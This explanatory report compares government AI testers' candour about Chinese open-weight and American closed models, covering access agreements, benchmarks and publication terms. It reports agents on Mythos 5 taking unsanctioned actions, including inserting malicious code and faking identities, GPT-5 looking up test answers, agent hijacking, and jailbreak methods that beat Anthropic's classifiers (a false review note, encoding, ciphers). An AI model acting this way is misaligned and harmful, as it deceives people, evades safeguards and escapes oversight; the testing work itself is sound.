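# Why government testers publish more about Chinese open-weight AI models than about American closed ones

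## Government testers and the two ways they reach a model

A government tester is a state body that evaluates artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its staff give a model tasks, in hacking or biology for example, and record what it can do, how it behaves and how easily its safety measures fail. The two best known are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Government testers have published critical evaluations of named Chinese models, including CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, but comparatively little about the American models they test before release. One possible reason is favouritism towards domestic firms. Another is how testers get access to models. Anyone can download the leading Chinese models, but a tester can examine an unreleased American model only if its developer agrees.

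### The two institutions

Britain set up its tester, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. The institute followed an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, gave the same reason in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute took its present name in 2025. In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent ministry and, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records, moved the institute to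 the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister.

The American body grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and gave it new duties, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI is to be industry's main government contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate capabilities that bear on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to assess the AI systems of "adversary" countries, including for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence.

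In autumn 2026, CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes that change. The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The body's model assessments still carry the name CAISI, so that is the clearest name for it at any date.

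CAISI, the American tester, is much smaller than Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both estimates imply between $80 million and $90 million for UK AISI, which reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The British government told the House of Lords that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by January 2026, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). CAISI has also lost two directors. The White House removed one in April 2026, four days into the job, and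 the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director.

Neither body licenses models. According to its founding paper, UK AISI is "not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. CAISI is in an even weaker position, because nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it, as Transformer observed in mid-2026. No statute defined its role at that point, although a House committee had just advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The US government does have other ways to stop a model. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, but CAISI played only a peripheral part in that decision.

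Car safety testing works differently, a contrast ABC News also draws. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. A government AI tester sets no binding standards, and it cannot get access to some models without asking the developer.

### Open-weight and closed models

A current AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

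A model is open-weight if its developer publishes that file, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file on its own servers, and people send requests and receive answers through an app or a paid connection for programmers. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed.

In no-consent testing, a government tester downloads a model's published weights and runs tests on its own machines, without needing the developer's permission or even telling it. The developer cannot withdraw access later, because it cannot recall copies already on other people's computers. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), treated the spread of open models as a reason for international cooperation, arguing that increasingly capable models "are distributed openly" and that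 no country can isolate itself from them.

A tester's access to a closed model depends largely on whether the model has been released. After release, a tester can open an account and try the model as any customer would, under the developer's terms of use, but the developer can see the traffic and close the account. Before release, only the developer can give a tester access. This pre-release access is arranged through an access agreement, often a memorandum of understanding. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI was receiving pre-release access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

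Some models are never released to the general public, and government testers can examine these only with the developer's permission. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it publicly, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing.

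The developer's cooperation also affects what the tester can examine. Training makes a model refuse certain requests, and that behavior is stored in its weights. The developer of a closed model usually adds system-level safeguards, which are separate programs that scan inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. An ordinary customer encounters both layers. A tester who wants to know what the model could do without the system-level safeguards needs the developer to switch them off.

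In July 2026, UK AISI ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks with internet access and without the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that catch hacking requests. AISI wanted to measure the models' maximum capability, so the results apply only loosely to normal commercial use, as eWeek cautions.

An open-weight model has no such outer layer when someone runs the bare file, and anyone who has the file can also retrain the model to refuse less. A tester can therefore remove the protection without help. But it may lack the developer's knowledge of elicitation, the testers' term for prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows what it can really do.

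### What counts as candour

Candour is how fully a tester publishes what it found. An outsider can judge it by whether the tester names the model, gives figures, includes results unfavourable to the developer, and publishes while people are still deciding how to use the model or guard against it.

UK AISI's account of the July 2026 tests names both models and covers 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to win over a maintainer. The press had these figures by 6 August. UK AISI had also released its findings on the original Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The July account gave prompt, detailed and unflattering results for two closed American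 models, so the general pattern has exceptions that any explanation must allow for.

A notice from September 2025 discloses much less. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI and UK AISI had identified security issues in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, but it gives no figures and doesn't describe the weaknesses. Readers had to go to the companies' blog posts to learn about the resulting improvements.

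A tester's findings often reach the public through the developer. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI, and none credited to CAISI, in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Such disclosures inform the public, but they are weak evidence of the tester's openness because the developer decides what to include.

If a tester examines a model and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it found a serious flaw and kept quiet or found little worth reporting. UK AISI's founding paper said the institute would share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, companies, international partners and the public, which left it discretion over what to publish. Publication counts alone are therefore not enough to judge a tester's candour. It helps to know what the tester examined, under what terms, and what later came out by other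 routes.

### The structural explanation and its rivals

The structural explanation attributes unequal candour to unequal terms of access, and it does not need any wish to protect domestic firms. It is a chain of five claims:

1. A tester can evaluate an open-weight model without the developer's consent.
2. Because the tester owes the developer nothing, no term of access restrains it from publishing the results.
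3. Early access to a closed model is voluntary, so the tester has it only because the developer chose to give it.
4. That access carries confidentiality: the tester must, or is expected to, keep some of what it learns to itself.
5. The access can be withdrawn.

Nationality matters in this explanation only because the leading Chinese developers have often published their weights, while the leading American ones have mostly kept theirs private. If the explanation is right, testers would be as blunt about an American open-weight model as about a Chinese one, and as discreet about a closed Chinese model they saw under an agreement as about a closed American one.

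In August 2026, government testing in Britain had no statutory basis and companies gave access voluntarily, although Narayan declined to rule out legislation. A month earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had called for a regulator with powers to compel access, arguing that UK AISI still relied on companies' cooperation. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's report.

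Testers can also lose access, as happened in the autumn of 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, and Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that testing had resumed, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The pressure came from a government, and the stated reason was the security of American systems, so the episode does not prove that a developer would cut off a tester for publishing harsh findings.

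Confidentiality terms are harder to establish from public documents. NIST announced the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The announcement covers access before and after release and feedback to the companies, but it doesn't mention confidentiality or termination.

Confidentiality and the risk of losing access can each restrain a tester without the other. If a developer promised UK AISI permanent access to all its models, the institute would still have to keep secret whatever it had agreed to keep secret. And a tester that examined a released model through an ordinary customer account, owing the developer no secrecy about the results, could still tone down its report because it hoped to see the next model early.

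New contract terms could allow a tester to publish, but it would be just as worried about losing access to the next model. A law that compelled access would remove most of that worry, but it might well include secrecy rules to protect trade secrets.

Other explanations could replace the structural one or add to it. CAISI's publications may simply reflect its mandate, since its official duties include looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems and serving as American industry's point of contact. Officials could also want to withhold a detailed account of what the most capable models can do in hacking or biology, even if the access agreement lets them publish it, because it might help an attacker. Finally, the White House may be controlling what CAISI makes public. This suspicion is based partly on the administration's halt to CAISI's assessment reports in June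 2026, and partly on the plan, described in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), to bring three of its senior officials under White House direction.

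## Testing an open-weight model without the developer's consent

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of how testing without the developer's consent works in practice. An appendix describes where CAISI got the weights, what hardware it ran them on and which safeguards it left in place.

### From download to publication

CAISI began by downloading the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone with enough storage could have done the same. The developer's only real control at this step is over whether to post the weights.

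The licence that comes with a model's weights could in principle forbid testing or the publication of results. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the MIT License, which lets anyone use, copy, modify and redistribute the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. AMD's *DeepSeek V4 Pro MXFP4* (2026) records that the chipmaker relied on this licence to publish a compressed version of the model. The August 2026 update has the same licence, according to the copy of DeepSeek's documentation in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

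Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, released Kimi K2 Thinking under the MIT license with one added condition. A company must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if it builds the model into a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. This condition doesn't apply to a government tester, which has no such product. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, classes Kimi K2 Thinking as "restricted use", presumably because of this condition. It classes DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Z.ai's GLM-5, an earlier model in the GLM-5.2 series, as unrestricted. Neither the MIT license nor Moonshot's version gives the developer a say over published test results. Moonshot also supplies its model "as is", without warranty, so it doesn't owe the tester any help.

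CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud-based servers, using Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. It did not use the developers' APIs (paid connections for programmers) or other hosting companies for either the Z.ai or the DeepSeek models, so neither developer could see the test questions, close an account or change the model during testing.

However, the results describe the downloaded weights and may not hold for the same model running elsewhere. CAISI warns that tests through an API could produce different results, especially on security and safeguards. Political answers can also vary depending on where the model runs. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 questions on ten kinds of China-sensitive topic. DeepSeek-R1's answers diverged from those of the comparison models in every category, but the copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud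 service did not show the same divergence.

A tester working without the developer's help also needs to check that it has set the model up correctly. To do this, CAISI reran two public tests for which Z.ai had published scores, the science test GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026, and its results matched Z.ai's. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to users.

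To draw out the models' full capabilities, CAISI relied on advice that developers publish for their customers. DeepSeek directs anyone deploying V4 to the model's Hugging Face page, where the documentation covers settings such as randomness and maximum answer length. Z.ai's page includes a prompt for mathematics questions, and GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without it. A developer could hinder testers by leaving out such advice, but its customers would then get worse results too.

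The Chinese developer has no say in which benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, testers use to score models, but American developers have some influence over the comparison. CAISI reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through APIs, and for the capability tests it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. It needed the companies' cooperation to finish its report on the Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Without it, CAISI could still have published GLM-5.2's scores, but blocked requests would have lowered the American models' scores and made the gap look smaller.

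CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and published it on 17 July, a month after the model's release (CAISI, 2026). The full report draws on CAISI's own tests and on results that Z.ai had already published. CAISI disputed Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability fell between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own software test, the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai could respond publicly, but it had no access agreement to invoke and no future access to withhold. The White House could stop publication, and had halted CAISI's assessment reports the month before.

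### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes CAISI's best-known evaluation, which was published on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its updated version R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. The other three are closed models that were already on sale. NIST's summary doesn't include hosting details for any of the seven. In the 2026 evaluations, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers.

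The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI later published individual scores for six of the seven models (all but GPT-5-mini) beside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, and these results were more mixed. DeepSeek lagged behind the best American model on nearly every test, but it beat some of the American models on some tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40%. But V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests, by 86.2% to 82.2% and by 77.6% to 66.7%, and beat gpt-oss at fixing real software bugs, by 54.8% to 42.6%.

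DeepSeek also did worse on cost. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 across 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

The security findings drew more attention, and one set concerned agent hijacking. An agent is a model with tools that let it read email, browse websites or run programs. To hijack one, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, hoping it will obey them instead of its user. CAISI says attackers typically aim to steal the user's data or run malicious code. In earlier hijacking tests, CAISI had used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank, each with its own tools.

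Agents running on R1-0528, which CAISI found to be DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents on the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. The ratio alone does not show how often the attacks worked, because it could come from success rates of 12% and 1% or of 60% and 5%.

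A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. When CAISI applied a common jailbreak to openly malicious requests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The difference matters most to a business that builds DeepSeek's model into a product for other people, because a criminal who downloads the weights can remove the refusals without a jailbreak.

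CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions, and DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did. The experiment with the Amazon-hosted R1 supports the finding that DeepSeek's model can answer such questions differently, but it also suggests that the size of the effect depends on who hosts the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that most of its comparison models were Western and that other choices could change the result. CAISI's comparison with American models has the same limitation.

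CAISI linked these weaknesses to the models' spread, with downloads up nearly 1,000% since January 2025. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the researchers cautioned that their findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. The Commerce Secretary was much less cautious in the press release.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

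Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time of its release, though still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at software engineering and multi-step hacking tasks. CAISI also called it "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That fits the results on Cybench, a hacking test where the two models tied at 40%, but seems to understate Kimi's gain on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, where it scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. On one mathematics test, Kimi had the highest score in CAISI's table, ahead of GPT-5.

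The Kimi evaluation also measured the share of CCP talking points that the model's answers agreed with in different languages. The share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528. It was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro came next, in a report of 1 May 2026. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It reached that figure through item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

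p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

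CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
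| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine. It also did well on cost, in contrast to the 2025 result. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

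The GLM-5.2 assessment contained the most good news for a Chinese developer. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. It matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall and the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in hacking. The best closed models were still well ahead. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

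GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking. CAISI used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each scenario, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that kept writing new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

Results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without an openly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

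In these safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters on, as they do for the public. GLM-5.2 ran without filters, as any downloaded copy would. The tests fairly compare what users receive, but they cannot separate the effect of better training from the effect of the filters. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

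In the three later evaluations, CAISI published GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and V4 Pro's lower costs as prominently as the models' weaknesses. This is evidence that it doesn't publish only what makes Chinese models look bad.

### What a tester still lacks

Downloading the weights is free, but running them can be expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill at least eleven of them, and running the model takes additional memory. A thorough run of a modern set of agent tests can cost more than $100,000, according to *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. That is a noticeable sum for CAISI, which has $10 million a year, and more than many of the academics who might want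 to check its work can afford.

Mistakes in the set-up are another risk. Lambert gives the example of Kimi K2 running on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Three bugs in the program kept the share of successful tool calls below 20%. After engineers fixed them, the share rose to 99.9% with the same weights. A developer would probably notice such a fault at once, but an outside tester might mistake it for a weakness of the model.

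To guard against this with V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That test is multiple-choice, so it would not reveal a problem with tool use. Two of V4 Pro's three worst results came on tests that use tools, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench. But the model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which also uses tools, so a serious fault seems unlikely.

*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) contains the most detailed technical criticism of the V4 Pro evaluation. Florian Brand, who wrote most of that passage, objects to the harness, the software that feeds a model instructions and carries out its actions. CAISI used a simple harness with a fixed limit on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Brand points out that developers train their models in more elaborate harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and argues that a comparison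 of the best open and closed models should give each model the harness and prompts it works best with.

A harness can greatly change a model's score. Lambert's lecture cites a puzzle environment in which Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built for it. CAISI says it used the same harness and token budgets throughout to make the results comparable. DeepSeek was therefore tested on the same terms as its rivals, but the results don't show what any of the models could do at their best. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek lost more than the American models, since they too were tested outside their own harnesses.

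Brand also objects that three of the nine benchmarks produce most of the gap. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand is right about the size of the gaps, since V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 in the table by at least 33 points on each of these three benchmarks and by no more than seven on any of the others.

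The weighting adds to the effect because CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 were V4 Pro's only tests in hacking and abstract reasoning, respectively. If only the nine benchmarks in the table were counted, the three that Brand singles out would carry half the total weight, and three mathematics tests on which the models nearly tied would share a fifth.

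According to its stated method, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them after seeing which ones made DeepSeek look worse. Tests on which every leading model scores above 90% do little to show which is better, so it is reasonable for harder tests to decide the ranking. But a different set, also fixed in advance, could have produced a different estimate of DeepSeek's lag.

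CAISI's estimate of eight months is towards the high end of other estimates, but not far outside them. DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Brand cites Epoch AI's index, which combines a different set of benchmarks in a similar way and shows open models three to seven months behind closed ones since R1. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Lambert partly disagrees with Brand and thinks closed models are further ahead.

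Having a model's weights does not let outsiders reproduce results from private benchmarks. Eric Hartford, who makes versions of open models with the refusals removed, attacked the 2025 report partly for this reason in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calling CAISI's use of "secret benchmarks" advocacy.

Testers have a good reason to keep test questions private: models can find the answers to public ones. When CAISI reviewed records of its own Cybench tests, it found that GPT-5 had looked up solutions online three times and OpenAI's o3 once, which inflated the American models' results. It found no such case for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528.

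Outsiders have to take PortBench on trust. CAISI has described what it tests but keeps the tasks private, since anyone who could see them could also train a model on them. CTF-Archive-Diamond is easier to check because CAISI built it from a public collection of challenges, and V4 Pro falls even further behind on it. Researchers who doubt CAISI's results on private tests can also download the same Chinese weights and write their own tests.

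Hartford also complained that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral, and so made a general weakness of open models look like a Chinese one. The complaint is only partly right, because one of the four American models, gpt-oss, was open-weight. But NIST's summary gives a single jailbreaking figure for the American models, so readers cannot tell how gpt-oss did on its own. The GLM-5.2 report does compare its model with open-weight and closed models separately, at least for hijacking.

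Hartford also complained that the 2025 report conflated two risks. DeepSeek's app sends prompts to servers in China, but a model running on the user's own computer need not send data anywhere. Hartford stressed that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in the weights, and NIST's summary reports none. However, the hijacking and jailbreaking results do not depend on where the data goes. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email can leak its user's passwords just as easily when it runs on an American server.

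## The agreements that give government early access to American models

CAISI has access agreements with five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The texts of these agreements do not appear to be public. Official announcements and the companies' accounts show fairly well what the two sides exchange, but reveal little about what CAISI has promised to keep secret. The claim that the agreements stop CAISI from publishing is therefore partly an inference from the terms developers generally give outside testers and from the federal law that protects business secrets.

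### From two agreements to five

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two agreements in August 2024, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. Both were memorandums of understanding, which state what the parties intend to do together and often aren't legally enforceable. According to NIST, the institute would receive "major new models" from each company and work with it on research into how to measure and reduce the models' risks. No law required any of this. NIST presented the agreements as building on President Biden's executive order and on developers' voluntary commitments to his administration.

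The original terms must have allowed some publication, because the American and British institutes issued joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in 2024. But CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on 5 May 2026, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said that the earlier partnerships now reflected the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. A spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Neither source explains what changed, so the 2024 reports don't show that CAISI could publish similar ones today.

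The May announcement describes how the testing works, though it later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. If officials classify the results, CAISI cannot publish them even with the developer's permission.

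NIST's press release also lists the purposes of the agreements, which are to support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and how international competition stands. The list does not include telling the public what CAISI found. The purposes it gives serve developers and officials, though a press release is weak evidence of what a contract contains.

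### What each side supplies

The fullest description of the exchange comes from a developer, Anthropic. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of its work with the two government testers, much of it on the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters designed to detect attempts to jailbreak a model. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

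Anthropic supplied the models in a range of configurations, from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also provided "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse. Testers can use these to measure a model's capabilities without refusals lowering the score, and to judge how harmful a successful jailbreak's output is.

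Anthropic also gave the testers details of how its safeguards were built, a record of known vulnerabilities, and its content rules, including specific requests that the model should refuse. They could see the classifiers' scores as well. With the scores, a tester can see how close a failed jailbreak came to working and adjust the next one, whereas an ordinary customer sees only that it failed.

Other developers do the same. The UK AI Security Institute reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed.

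In return, the testers supply labour and expertise that a company may lack, particularly in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. They report their findings to the developer while it can still act on them. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. They found that a request could get past an early classifier if it came with a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests, by encoding the exchange so that the classifiers did not recognise it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because patching that one attack would have left similar ones open.

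Other attacks used ciphers or broke a harmful phrase into harmless-looking pieces. The testers also wrote software that improved its own attacks step by step and turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. When Anthropic published its account in September 2025, it was still using this result to improve its defences.

The public learned of these serious findings from Anthropic, not from CAISI's notice that month. Anthropic's post describes the attacks by type but doesn't give their success rates or the time each took to find. CAISI's DeepSeek report, published the same month, includes a jailbreaking rate for American models, but that rate is for a common jailbreak, not for the attacks its staff built with inside knowledge of Anthropic's defences.

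Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the developer privately and wait for a fix before they publish, which is sound practice because an early announcement would help attackers. Anthropic can repair a closed model for every customer at once, while DeepSeek cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. But this justifies only a delay. Once Anthropic had closed the false-review loophole, CAISI could have published the old attack's success rate, which would have been of little use to a criminal.

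### What is known about confidentiality, publication and termination

The best public evidence about publication terms comes from the companies' dealings with outside evaluators of all kinds. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compares the terms at several developers. It is part of the institute's index of company safety practices and draws on company documents and the developers' answers to a survey.

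| Developer | What outside evaluators may publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, testing before release | Evaluators work under a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's approval to publish |
| OpenAI, independent testing of a released model | Evaluators need no approval |
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after the company has reviewed the text and possibly redacted it |
| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
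| Google DeepMind | No publication terms given; the company's own experts write the reports and don't name the evaluators |
| Z.ai | Evaluators need no approval once the model is out |

OpenAI's two sets of terms are strong evidence for the structural explanation, because the developer's nationality is constant and only the form of access varies. An evaluator needs permission to publish what it learned before a model's release, but not what it learns independently about the same model afterwards. Z.ai's terms are looser than OpenAI's pre-release terms, even though Z.ai gives outside evaluators a version of its model without filters or refusal training. A tester who asked Z.ai for help would apparently keep the right to publish after release.

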